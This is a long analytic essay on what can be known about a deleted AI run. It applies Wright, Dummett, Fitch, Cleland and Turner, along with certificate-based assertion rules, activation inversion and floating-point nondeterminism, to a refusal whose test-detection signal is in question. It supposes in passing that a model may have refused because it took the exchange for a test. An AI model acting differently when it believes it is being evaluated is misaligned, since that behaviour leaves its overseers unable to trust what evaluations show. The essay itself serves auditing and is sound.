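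Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, points out that definitions like this work only if creating the good conditions could not change whether the statement is true. Suppose that attaching the monitor would disturb the run and lower a signal of 3.001 to 2.999. The signal exceeded 3.0 in the actual, unmonitored run, but anyone watching a monitor would have believed that it didn't. Defining truth by a single ideal state of inquiry has the same problem. "Inquiry will never reach its ideal state" is probably true, but nobody who had reached that state would believe it.

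Putnam returned to a form of realism in the 1990s. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a jury acquitted of the 1892 murders of her father and stepmother. Putnam wrote that if it is true that she killed them with an axe, it is true simply because she did, and that there is nothing magical in the thought that some killers escape detection. A realist can likewise say that a claim about the numbers a machine's memory once held is true if the memory held them, even if no one can now find out.

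### Superassertibility

Wright's own proposal does without ideal conditions. It asks whether an ordinary, careful investigation could justify a statement, and whether that justification would last however much anyone learned afterwards. Let i ⊩ p mean that the state of information i warrants p, and let j ≥ i mean that j enlarges or otherwise improves on i. Then:

p is superassertible if and only if there is an attainable i such that i ⊩ p, and j ⊩ p for every attainable j ≥ i.

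Suppose a log shows a signal of 4.1, and an unread maintenance report shows that the logger was broken that day. The log alone warrants the claim that the signal was 4.1, but the log and report together do not. The log therefore doesn't make the claim superassertible, even if nobody ever opens the report.

Wright requires the state of information to be accessible "in principle", and the verdict on a deleted run depends on when it has to be accessible. If it must be attainable now, neither "the signal exceeded 3.0" nor its negation is superassertible once every trace has gone. That may sound like a harmless gap, but anyone who equates truth with superassertibility in this sense runs into a contradiction:

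1. If the claim is true, evidence for it is attainable.
2. The deletion was complete, so no evidence for it is attainable.
3. The claim is therefore not true, which makes its negation true.
4. Evidence for the negation is therefore attainable.
5. But the deletion removed that evidence as well.

Wright points out that the inference from "no evidence for p" to "evidence for not-p" makes every question decidable only if we also assume that evidence for p either is or isn't available. He therefore recommends giving up that assumption, and with it part of classical logic, as intuitionists do. This helps when nobody knows whether evidence will turn up, but not when somebody can establish that none will, because steps 1 to 5 are valid for an intuitionist too. Anti-realists who want to keep the word "now" must therefore deny that anybody could ever establish that a deletion was complete.

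The alternative is to require only that the evidence was attainable at the time. Torices Degollado (2025), in *Superafirmabilidad, justificación, y los retos de una verdad antirrealista*, reports that Wright moved towards this weaker interpretation, on which it is enough that evidence is or was accessible to a rational person able to recognise it. An engineer could have monitored layer 20 and read 4.1. The deletion removed information rather than enlarging it, so it cannot defeat the warrant the engineer would have had. The value claim is therefore superassertible, even though nobody took the reading and nobody can now.

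William James, Peirce's friend and fellow pragmatist, gave much the same answer when critics asked him about events in the planet's early history that had left no trace. Fuhrmann (2004) reports in *The Truth According to James* that James replied that nothing in the nature of such events makes them impossible to know, and that their truth consists only in the possibility of knowing them.

The weaker reading gives the verdict most people want, but it requires a fact about what the engineer would have read. Dummett's later view had the same requirement. If the monitor would have shown 4.1 because 4.1 was in memory, then the stored number is what makes the claim true, and the realist can reasonably ask what the imaginary engineer adds.

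Torices Degollado raises a different objection to Wright, who thinks of improving a state of information as adding to it without losing anything. Real inquirers lose evidence permanently, and most of what we assert rests partly on past evidence. Torices Degollado therefore treats assertion as involving trust. A person who asserts something on good grounds trusts that those grounds will last unless contrary evidence appears. This could help an analyst who read the log before somebody deleted it, but it doesn't help when nobody ever looked at the signal, because then there were never any grounds to trust.

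Wright holds that superassertibility can serve as truth only for subjects where a claim cannot be true unless evidence for it could be found. Comedy may be one such subject, since it is odd to suppose that a joke is funny although nobody could ever find it funny. The value of a number in a computer's memory does not depend on evidence in this way. Claims about what a model represented are a better candidate. If a model represented whatever the best interpretation of its activations and dispositions would attribute to it, then no content could have been hidden from an ideal interpreter who had the full record at the time. Somebody could then be a realist about the signal and still hold that truths about what the model took the exchange to be are limited by the evidence that once existed.

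Other truths seem to be always out of reach. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, gives the example of how much matter of a certain type a black hole contains. No information that would settle this can get out, yet we can easily conceive of there being an answer. Timothy Kenyon replies that such thoughts may only reflect a realist idea of truth we already had. Hoffmann accepts that what we can conceive is a fallible guide to what is possible, but thinks it still counts as evidence. Kenyon's broader defence also has a drawback. Tomassi says in *Truth, warrant and superassertibility* that Kenyon admits it depends on a realist notion of absolute warrant, whereas Wright started from warrant that new evidence can defeat.

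### Detectors that make mistakes

Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many of our tests are not "sure fire", even in ideal conditions. Consider a detector that reports whether a signal exceeded 3.0 and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. Suppose the signal exceeded 3.0 in half of 10,000 runs, and the detector's reports are the only surviving evidence. The detector will report "above" correctly for about 4,750 runs and wrongly for about 250, so a report of "above" is right 95% of the time. If that is enough for warrant, the roughly 250 false claims are warranted, and they are also superassertible because no evidence we could now obtain would correct them.

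If we also count the further readings that somebody could have taken during the run, no claim that depends on this detector alone is superassertible, whether true or false. If the errors are independent, a majority of three readings is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, but the definition requires warrant to survive every attainable enlargement of the evidence, including the unlucky ones. Suppose the signal was above 3.0 and the detector reported this correctly. Two more readings could both be wrong, with a probability of 0.25%, and the evidence would then favour "below". However many correct readings somebody had collected, a longer series of errors could outweigh them.

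Edwards constructs a revised notion that allows for fallible tests. He then argues that an anti-realist who uses it can no longer explain the meanings of probability statements from the meanings of their parts.

Deborah Smith (2007), in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, argues against the claim that superassertibility behaves like truth. Any truth predicate should satisfy the equivalence schema, which here is "it is superassertible that p if and only if p". A realist will offer the deleted signal as a counterexample. Wright answers that this assumes a second notion of truth that doesn't depend on evidence. He tries to support the schema by arguing that having warrant for p amounts to having warrant for "p is superassertible". Smith argues that his proof needs a premise that is implausible on its face and that nobody has properly motivated. Even with that premise, she argues,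 the proof would be invalid in intuitionistic logic, which Wright's anti-realist has independent reasons to adopt.

The detector also makes Wright's supporting argument look doubtful. An analyst who relies on 100 of its reports of "above" may have warrant for each of the 100 value claims. But she should expect about five of them to be wrong, and therefore open to correction if better evidence exists. So it seems possible to have good enough evidence to assert something without having good evidence that no further information would overturn it.

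### The signal was high and nobody will ever know it

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that challenges every view on which all truths are knowable. Let Kp mean that somebody knows p at some time. The knowability principle is that, for every p, if p is true, then Kp is possible. Dabay's version of the proof uses the statement "p, and nobody ever knows p", or p ∧ ¬Kp.

1. Suppose somebody knows p ∧ ¬Kp.
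2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts, so somebody knows p, and somebody knows ¬Kp.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so ¬Kp is true and nobody ever knows p. This contradicts step 2.
4. It is therefore impossible to know p ∧ ¬Kp.
5. By the knowability principle, p ∧ ¬Kp is therefore never true.
6. In classical logic it follows that if p is true, somebody knows p at some time.

So if every truth can be known, every truth is known. Suppose the signal was above the threshold and nobody will ever know it. An engineer with a monitor could have known the first part during the run, but nobody could ever know both parts, because knowing the first would make the second false. Reading "attainable" as "attainable at the time" doesn't help, because nobody could have known both parts then either. The argument applies even if no records are deleted. Suppose a company keeps perfect records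 of a million runs and nobody ever examines them. If every truth can be known, then by Fitch's result the signal wasn't above the threshold in any of those runs, and by the same reasoning it wasn't at or below the threshold in any of them.

Dabay groups the replies into four families: weaken the knowability principle, reject a rule of inference, limit where a rule applies, or accept the conclusion and argue that it isn't absurd. Someone who believes, like George Berkeley, that God perceives everything could take the last option, but an auditor probably can't.

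Intuitionists reject step 6. From step 5 they infer only that if p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows p, which is weaker than saying that somebody does know it. But they can also infer from step 5 that if nobody ever knows p, p is false. So if somebody establishes that nobody will ever know whether the value claim is true, it follows that both the claim and its negation are false, which is the same contradiction as before.

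Restricting the principle is simpler. An anti-realist could exempt statements that, like Fitch's, would become false if anybody knew them, and still hold that the plain value claim was knowable at the time. They would then have to admit that some truths are unknowable.

Dabay prefers to weaken "knowable" to "justifiable", because a justified belief can be false, so step 3 fails. Suppose the weights survive but the refusal's transcript does not, and tests show that the signal exceeds 3.0 in 99% of similar refusals. An analyst could be justified in believing both that it exceeded 3.0 in this run and that nobody will ever know whether it did. If the weights are gone too, she has no such justification, so Dabay's principle still excludes the truth that a realist most wants to keep.

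### From a theory of meaning to a rule for asserting

Dummett's programme was an attempt to explain what sentences mean by saying when people may assert them. Wright (2012), in *Meaning and Assertibility*, judges that this idea, assertibilism, lost the debate it provoked. He had been one of the programme's most sympathetic readers, which gives his verdict some weight.

One of his reasons is that different meanings can share the same conditions of assertion. An analyst may assert "the signal exceeded 3.0" exactly when she may assert "all the evidence is that the signal exceeded 3.0". But the two differ as parts of longer sentences. "If the signal exceeded 3.0, the later layers received a high value" concerns the network, while "If all the evidence is that the signal exceeded 3.0, the later layers received a high value" makes what the layers received depend on the analyst's evidence. Conversely,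 a single meaning can have many conditions of assertion. A stored activation, a recomputation and a reliable witness could each support the claim about the signal, and how much each supports it depends on what else the analyst believes.

Wright also argues that assertibility presupposes truth. People assert things on purpose, and evidence can justify an action only given a goal. The same evidence might justify a lie if the speaker's goal were to deceive. We can ask whether evidence justifies an assertion only because we assume that the speaker is trying to tell the truth. This defeats a theory meant to explain meaning without using truth, but it does not undermine a rule about when to assert. Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, notes that a fully warranted assertion still fails in one way if it is untrue. Someone writing an incident report can therefore aim at truth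 and use warrant to decide what the report may include.

Wright's distinction between overriding and neutralising evidence is useful for such reports. Suppose an investigator claims that a value was 4.1 because a log shows 4.1. Overriding evidence makes a stronger case for the opposite conclusion without discrediting the log, and it entitles her to deny the claim. Neutralising evidence doesn't dispute what the log shows, but it removes the log's support for the claim. For example, she might learn that the software wrote 4.1 whenever it had no reading. She must then withdraw the claim, but she has no reason to deny it. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" cannot record this outcome.

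Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm permits people to assert only what they know. The analyst who trusted a normally reliable logger on the day it malfunctioned blamelessly broke this norm, because her claim was false and nobody can know something false. Jennifer Lackey's norm requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, and the analyst met that requirement. Torices Degollado adds that the knowledge norm would be unworkable if speakers had to check that they had met it, since they would need to know that they know, then know that they know that, and so on.

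### Jülich's certificates

A speaker can satisfy both norms without showing anyone her evidence. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a stricter rule for AI systems that make public claims in high-stakes matters. A system may flatly assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate that an auditor can check and the people affected can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". Jülich takes the idea from Brouwer, who held that a mathematician may assert that something exists only after constructing it. Jülich doesn't adopt Brouwer's theory of truth.

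Jülich's rule covers claims about the world, such as whether a politician is corrupt, and claims about a system's own computations, such as whether a score lies within certain bounds. He argues that no one is entitled to state a score until a procedure has produced something that others can check, even if the system is reliable and a deterministic program has already fixed that score.

Suppose a checked procedure shows that a score s lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, and the threshold is τ. Jülich's rules for the claim s ≥ τ are:

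- licensed assertion if ℓ ≥ τ
- licensed denial if u < τ
- Undetermined in all other cases.

A best estimate above a threshold isn't enough to assert that the threshold is met if the bounds lie on both sides of it. In Jülich's fictional example, an official counts as corrupt only if, among other things, he received a benefit worth at least $500,000. Early records put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, so this condition is Undetermined. Subpoenaed records later put it between $760,000 and $840,000, which is enough to assert that the condition holds.

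A certificate must state its assumptions, the origin of its evidence and the case to which it applies, as well as its bounds. A sound recomputation of another run would prove nothing about the refusal, just as a sound report about a different lease by the same official proves nothing about this one. When a system returns Undetermined, it must give a reason: missing evidence, an inadequate certificate, bounds that settle neither side, exhausted computing resources, or adequate certificates for both sides.

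Jülich insists that the three statuses mark entitlement, not truth. Undetermined is not a third truth value, and denying a claim requires a certificate for its negation, not just a failure to find one for the claim. An auditor therefore cannot deny that the signal exceeded 3.0 just because its record is gone. Jülich's rule also differs from the knowledge norm, since an engineer who watched the monitor and remembers the reading may know that the signal was high and still have no certificate. Conversely, a certificate may meet every requirement while the claim is false, for instance because somebody tampered with the evidence in a way the rules did not anticipate.

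Jülich's design lemma shows what a system would need in order to do without the answer Undetermined. Suppose a system always answers yes or no within its declared scope and resources, and always has an adequate certificate for its answer. Jülich proves that it then supplies a procedure that decides every case in that scope and produces the evidence. Given any case, the system returns a verdict with a finite record of certificates. The procedure searches the record for a certificate that establishes the verdict, which must be there by assumption, and returns both. So where no such procedure exists, no system can answer every question with yes or no and have an adequate certificate for every answer.

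An auditor who promises a certified yes or no about every past run is also promising that enough evidence survives from each one. If that evidence has been deleted, the auditor can't keep the promise and could instead issue verdicts without certificates, count missing evidence as grounds for denial, or declare the difficult runs out of scope. Jülich prefers to keep the scope and return Undetermined. He warns that a low rate of Undetermined may just mean that somebody has narrowed the scope. For example, a company could exclude every run older than its 30-day retention period.

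The proposal has drawbacks that Jülich acknowledges. Somebody has to choose the thresholds and standards, and no certificate can justify that choice. A verdict of Undetermined that never changes can look like an accusation. It also gives no guidance on how to act, for example to a benefits office that must decide whether to pay by a legal deadline.

### The refusal under three statuses

Jülich wrote about what AI systems may say, but his rule applies equally well to people who report on those systems. Asserting the analyst's claim that the signal exceeded 3.0 requires a lower bound on the signal above 3.0, and denying it requires an upper bound of 3.0 or less.

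| What survives | Evidence about the signal | Status of "the signal exceeded 3.0" |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Stored activations give 4.1, with a small known rounding error and a verified link to this run | Licensed assertion |
| Reproducible record | Recomputation gives 4.1 | Licensed assertion if there is also adequate evidence that the original machine ran the program correctly; otherwise Undetermined |
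| Partial record, wide margin | Bounds of 4.0 to 4.2 that cover every setting the run could have had | Licensed assertion |
| Partial record, narrow margin | Bounds of 2.9 to 3.1 | Undetermined: the bounds settle neither side |
| Outputs only | The wording of the refusal | Undetermined: missing evidence |
| Nothing | None | Undetermined: missing evidence |

If the stored activations had given 2.2 instead, the top row would read "licensed denial". If the record is reproducible, a cryptographic proof made at the time of the original run could strengthen the link between that run and the recomputation.

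The certificate rule is most demanding when the record is partial. An analyst whose three recomputations gave 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 can reasonably believe that the signal exceeded 3.0, but those three results do not bound the results for the settings she didn't try. She would satisfy Lackey's norm but not Jülich's. It seems sensible to let her write "probably above 3.0", with the three results attached, and to reserve the unqualified assertion for cases where the bounds cover every setting.

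A realist and Dummett's anti-realist can both enter "Undetermined" in the last row. "Unknown" would favor the realist, because it implies that the claim is true or false even though nobody knows which. If somebody later finds a backup, the entry can change to a licensed assertion, though the two may still disagree about whether the claim was true before the backup was found.

The content claim, that the model took the exchange for a test, remains Undetermined even with a full record unless a public standard already exists for what counts as doing so. Jülich's rule forbids inventing a standard just to get a verdict. If auditors did agree on one, an assertion would be warranted only relative to it, and a critic could accept every number and still reject the standard. The claim that the refusal needed the signal is also Undetermined without the weights, however complete the stored activations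 are.

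## What outputs and other traces reveal about a finished run

An auditor who enters "Undetermined: missing evidence" has judged that nothing left over from a run can settle the claim. Geologists and palaeontologists regularly make such judgements because they can't repeat the events they study and must work from traces. Philosophers have debated how much traces can establish, using asteroids, dinosaurs and broken windows as examples. As with Dummett, this report's applications to networks go beyond what these philosophers wrote.

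### Why past events leave so many traces

The optimistic view rests on what David Lewis (1979) called the asymmetry of overdetermination. He defined a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions at one time that, given the laws of nature, guarantees the fact. A fact is overdetermined at a time if it has two or more essentially different determinants at that time. Earlier conditions rarely overdetermine later events. The usual example of an exception is a victim shot through the heart by two bullets at once. But Lewis suggested that later conditions overdetermine earlier events on a huge scale, because whatever happens leaves many different traces, and many separate combinations of them would each be enough to determine what happened.

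Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, used the asymmetry to answer critics such as Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, who called historical hypotheses unscientific because no experiment can test them. A few pieces of glass are enough to show that a window broke. A criminal has to remove footprints, fingerprints and particles of skin separately, and any trace left behind might lead to a conviction. Historical scientists therefore propose rival explanations and search for a "smoking gun", a trace that shows which explanation is the best available. In 1980, for example, Luis and Walter Alvarez reported about thirty times the normal concentration of iridium in rock from the end of the dinosaurs' age, which left volcanoes and an asteroid as the plausible sources. Shocked quartz, which geologists knew only from impact craters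 and the sites of nuclear explosions, then convinced most of them that the source was an asteroid.

Experimenters face the opposite difficulty, because a local cause does not guarantee its effect. A short circuit, for example, burns down a house only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. Experimenters therefore spend much of their effort varying the background conditions. Cleland concludes that historical and experimental science each use the evidence available to them, and that neither is inferior.

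*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals, which he based on the asymmetry, fails for many ordinary irreversible processes. Cleland assumes less than Lewis, because she allows that a few traces may only make a past event very probable.

Even so, her argument doesn't apply well to a data centre. A retention script can delete a day's transcripts with one instruction, and software overwrites activations as it computes the next ones. Engineers also design digital memory so that a cell holding a 1 behaves the same whatever it held before. Backup copies of a log are further evidence of what the log contained, but they repeat any error the logger made about the run.

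The run also warmed the chip, and Lewis would presumably count the dispersed heat among the traces of the signal. He conceded that no human detective could read most traces, but his purposes required only that they exist. If such traces count as evidence "in principle", no deletion is ever complete, and an anti-realist could accept that the value claim is true or false even after every readable record has gone. But Dummett had in mind only beings like us, and no such being will recover the value from the dispersed heat.

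### Turner's lost bet

Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, replied that Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow from the asymmetry. An event may have left enough traces to determine what happened, while the evidence people can use fits several hypotheses equally well. He argued that such ties are more common in historical science than in experimental science, and that historical science is inferior in at least that respect.

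Turner calls two rival hypotheses locally underdetermined when they fit all the current evidence equally well, neither is clearly simpler or more explanatory, and background theory gives some reason to think the tie will never break. This often happens because some process has destroyed information. In an example from Elliott Sober, a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" is similar, since it might follow a high test signal, a high harm signal, or both.

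Turner's own example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he predicted nobody would probably ever know. His prediction soon proved wrong. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures containing pigment, whose shape indicates colour. By 2010 palaeontologists had inferred that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

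In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) revisits the mistake. He thinks the colours were underdetermined given what scientists knew about fossilisation in 2005, and he denies that one success justifies general optimism. How much information survives is an empirical question, which palaeontologists have studied by heating feathers under pressure to see what fossilisation does to melanosomes.

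He also separates the bet that current methods won't answer a question from the much riskier bet that no future method will. If the activations are stored, they justify at most a bet about current methods, because a better interpretability technique might find what today's methods miss. If both the activations and the input are gone, it seems safe to bet against future methods too, about as safe as Turner's bet that nobody will ever learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit. Engineers have one advantage over palaeontologists here, because they built the process that destroyed the information and can often calculate how much it destroyed.

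### Fine and coarse claims

Turner observes that answering a question usually raises more detailed ones. Once scientists know the colour of an adult *Sinosauropteryx*, they can ask what colour the hatchlings were, which the fossils may not show. Traces can therefore overdetermine a coarse description of an event but underdetermine a more detailed one, which suggests that optimists and pessimists have partly been talking about different claims.

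Claims about the signal in the refusal also vary in precision. "It exceeded 3.0" is less precise than "it was between 4.0 and 4.2", which is less precise than "it was 4.1". A claim can't safely be more precise than the least precise part of its support. If a monitor logs its readings to the nearest whole number, no theory can recover 4.1 from a logged 4. A precise record doesn't help much either if the theory connecting it to the claim is crude. Suppose the log gives the probability of the first word of the refusal as 0.9731, but we know only that refusals and high test signals tend to go together. The four decimal places then add almost no information about the signal. When the evidence doesn't favor one claim over another, an investigator can look for more precise evidence or make a less precise claim that the existing evidence supports.

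Adrian Currie thinks this debate pays too little attention to what people do with data. Currie (2016), in *The Swamp Zombie's Journey*, points out that evidence has a history, and uses Sabina Leonelli's distinction between phenomena-time, when the events under study happen, and data-time, when people produce and manage the data about them. Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, argues that underdetermination is a bad way to frame the challenges of historical science. Scientists can sometimes decide between hypotheses that fit the other evidence equally well by using legacy data, which earlier researchers collected with other technology, if they know enough about how those researchers worked. Currie would rather study how scientists make the most of scarce evidence than estimate how much of the past is knowable in general.

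His approach suits AI logs at least as well as it suits fossils. The refusal took a few seconds, but its log may last for years, and in that time people may shorten it, convert it to another format and replace the classifier that scored it. A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret later unless somebody also kept the classifier, or at least a description of its scale and error rates. Once a flagged chat is gone and only Anthropic's scores for it remain, an investigator would have the scores but not the text they apply to.

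### What each trace keeps and what it loses

The most familiar trace is the reply, which shows the tokens the software sampled but not how likely the alternatives were. A refusal that had a probability of 0.98 looks the same as one that had a probability of 0.40. Saving the reply as ordinary text can lose a little more information, since different token sequences can sometimes produce the same string. Logs may also truncate the input. A common worry is that a log of the conversation may omit the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message.

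Logged probabilities restore some of what sampling removed. Let g be the final vector, which the model converts into scores, and let uᵢ be the list of weights that produces the score for token i, so that zᵢ = uᵢ · g. (If the model adds a constant to each score, the analyst can subtract it.) For any two tokens i and j, the formula for the probabilities gives:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · g / T

Someone who has the weights and the temperature T gets one linear equation about g from each such comparison. A log of the 20 most likely tokens gives at most 19 independent equations for 4,096 unknowns. A log of 4,097 tokens could in principle give enough equations to solve for g, although rounding the probabilities would make the answer less precise. Even then, the solution would be the vector at the top of the stack, not the layer 20 vector that the analyst's claim was about.

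The key-value cache holds much more information about the run. In the first layer, attention has not yet mixed in information from other positions, so each key and value depends only on the token and its position. Someone with the weights can identify the token by computing the first-layer key for every token in the vocabulary and finding the match. In later layers, the keys and values at each position also depend on the earlier text, so a word near the start of the prompt affects thousands of later entries. While the cache exists, the prompt is overdetermined much as Lewis and Cleland describe. If the software evicts one early entry to free memory, an analyst could try all 100,000 candidates for the missing token and see which fits the later entries. Two missing tokens would mean testing ten billion pairs, and three would mean testing 10¹⁵ combinations. None of these methods works once the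 software evicts the rest of the cache.

A monitor score reduces thousands of activations to one number, and a log may round that number. As with recomputed values, the imprecision matters only near the threshold. If the threshold is 3.0, a score logged as 3.0 to one decimal place could have been 2.96, which is below it, or 3.04, which is above it.

A run's effects in the world can outlast all these records. After the refusal, the server's access logs may still exist, and a colleague may have an annoyed email from the user. The email is decent evidence of a refusal. The surviving logs are weaker evidence, because they would also exist if the model had written the script and the user had never run it.

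### Counting the bits

The text of a reply contains far less data than the activations computed while producing it. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits of information, a maximum reached only if every token was equally likely. One activation vector of width 4,096, at 16 bits per number, occupies 65,536 bits, so matching its size would take nearly 4,000 tokens. Collecting more of the reply doesn't close the gap, because each new token comes with new vectors in every layer.

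So nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary activation vector from one token. The comparison still leaves open whether text can establish claims about activations, for two reasons.

How much a trace can tell us about a finished run depends on how closely the trace is tied to the answer we want. Suppose we want to know whether a signal exceeded 3.0, a yes-or-no question that one bit is enough to answer. Suppose also that half of all requests of a certain kind push the signal above 3.0, and that the model refuses 90% of those requests and 30% of the others. A refusal then raises the probability that the signal exceeded 3.0 from 50% to 75%. On average, learning whether the model refused supplies about 0.3 bits. A reliable monitor that saved only the word "above" or "below" would supply nearly the full bit.

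The other reason is that a vector's size in memory can exceed the amount of information someone lacks about it. The weights and the complete input determine the activations, apart from small numerical variation between machines. A 100-token prompt carries at most 1,661 bits, so the vector at its end can't give someone who has the weights more than 1,661 bits of new information, even though it occupies 65,536 bits of memory. The reply doesn't need to carry the activations, because an analyst can recompute them from the weights and the complete input.

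The limit matters when part of the input or the weights is missing. Suppose the log omitted a system prompt of 50 tokens, which could have carried up to 830 bits. The recomputed signal is 1.8 with the user's message alone and 4.1 with a system prompt that mentions an evaluation. If the refusal is equally likely either way, and no other copy of the system prompt survives, the analyst can't tell whether the signal exceeded 3.0, even with every weight. The claim that it did then meets Turner's conditions for local underdetermination.

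If the weights are gone, the analyst can neither recompute the signal nor run new tests to find out how often refusals accompany high signals, and must rely on whatever tests people ran earlier. Cleland describes a similar situation on Mars. In 1976 the Viking landers added nutrients to Martian soil, and the soil gave off gas, as it would if it contained microbes. Heating a sample stopped the reaction, which also pointed to life. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst. Nobody had anticipated these results, and the landers could not carry out the extra experiments needed to explain them, so the dispute continued for decades. An investigator of a withdrawn model may likewise have old test results that only new tests could explain, and no way to run those tests.

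### From activations back to the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model almost surely maps different prompts to different internal states, which might seem to remove these limits. This property is called injectivity. Many people had assumed that language models lack it, because steps such as normalisation can map different vectors to the same one.

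The proof treats the weights as the variable. For two different prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the vector at the last token of s when the weights are θ, and define:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts have the same final vector only where h is zero. The model consists of smooth operations called real-analytic, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so h is not zero everywhere. They then show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. Therefore, with probability one, all prompts up to the model's maximum length still have different final vectors after any finite number of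 steps.

The researchers also searched for collisions, in which different prompts produce the same last-token vector. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, about five billion pairs, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts, compared over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They found none when they stored the weights less precisely, either.

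The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in about 28 seconds on average. It also works with noisy vectors, as long as the error in each is less than half the distance between the correct vector and the nearest vector produced by a wrong candidate.

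The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but real machines round. At 16 bits per number, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors of width 4,096, and once prompts reach 3,946 tokens there are more prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a final vector. Such a pair is unlikely to turn up by accident, but on real machines "invertible" has to mean something weaker than it does in the theorem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise holds that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and are invertible only for restricted inputs.

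The more important limit for investigators is that the result lets them recover the prompt from the activations, but not the activations from the reply, because countless prompts and internal states can end in the same refusal. A single score can't identify a prompt either, because a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, fewer than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Recovering the prompt also requires the weights, and SIPIT needs the vectors at every position as well. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the last vector alone.

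The result also provides little evidence about content claims. Recovering the word "evaluation" from a vector shows that the vector carries information about that word. The prompt already carried the same information, so the recovery can't show that the model represented the exchange as a test.

It is most useful when a transcript has been lost. If somebody deleted the text of the refusal but a copy of the cache survived, an analyst with the weights could recover the prompt and then recompute the signal. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, and that the same data-protection duties should apply to both. If regulators agree, a company that must delete a conversation will also have to delete the activations from it, and full records will become rarer.

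### The grain each trace supports in the refusal

The table covers each trace on its own, except where it mentions the weights, on the assumption that the trace is genuine and comes from this run.

| Trace | Finest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The user's annoyed email | The model probably refused |
| The reply | The model refused in these words |
| The reply, with earlier tests on similar requests | The signal exceeded 3.0 with some probability, such as 75% |
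| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest first tokens | How likely the model was to begin its reply this way |
| A monitor's flag, "above 3.0" | The signal exceeded 3.0, if the monitor measured this signal correctly |
| A monitor's score, 4.1 to one decimal place | The signal was between 4.05 and 4.15, on the same condition |
| The complete key-value cache, with the weights | The exact prompt, and from it a recomputed signal |
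| The complete input, with the weights | The signal, up to numerical variation |

A trace's size has little to do with how specific a claim it supports. The one-bit flag supports the analyst's value claim better than a 500-word refusal does. But somebody had to choose the flag's signal and threshold before the run. If an investigator later suspects the harm signal instead, the flag won't help, whereas the complete input and the weights would help with either question. A company that keeps the weights but can store only a few kilobytes per run would therefore usually do better to store the whole input, including the system prompt, than a larger set of scores.

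None of these traces establishes the content claim or the causal claim by itself. If the refusal had included the sentence "This looks like a test", the transcript would prove that the model wrote the sentence, but not that it refused for that reason. The harm signal could have settled the decision before the model wrote the sentence.

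## Running the computation again

An analyst who has the weights and the complete input can feed the request back into the model, read the signal at layer 20, and compare it with the threshold. But the same model can compute slightly different activations from the same input, even at temperature zero on working hardware. So what the re-run shows about the original run depends on why the activations vary and by how much.

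### Why the numbers change

Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can store after 1.0 is 1.0078125.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition changes the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which the computer rounds to 1.0078125 because that is slightly nearer than 1.0. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same total for these three numbers, though not for every set of three.

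A forward pass contains very many much longer sums. A graphics processor (GPU) often speeds up a long sum by dividing it among its cores and then adding the partial totals. How it divides the sum depends on the kernel, which is the program that carries out one operation on the GPU. The software chooses kernels partly by how much work arrives at once, and servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores, which changes the order of addition.

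Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation between runs of ordinary language models to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. An analyst who re-runs the refusal alone on an idle machine is therefore likely to add the numbers in a different order from the original run. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. The paper rejects this explanation because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit.

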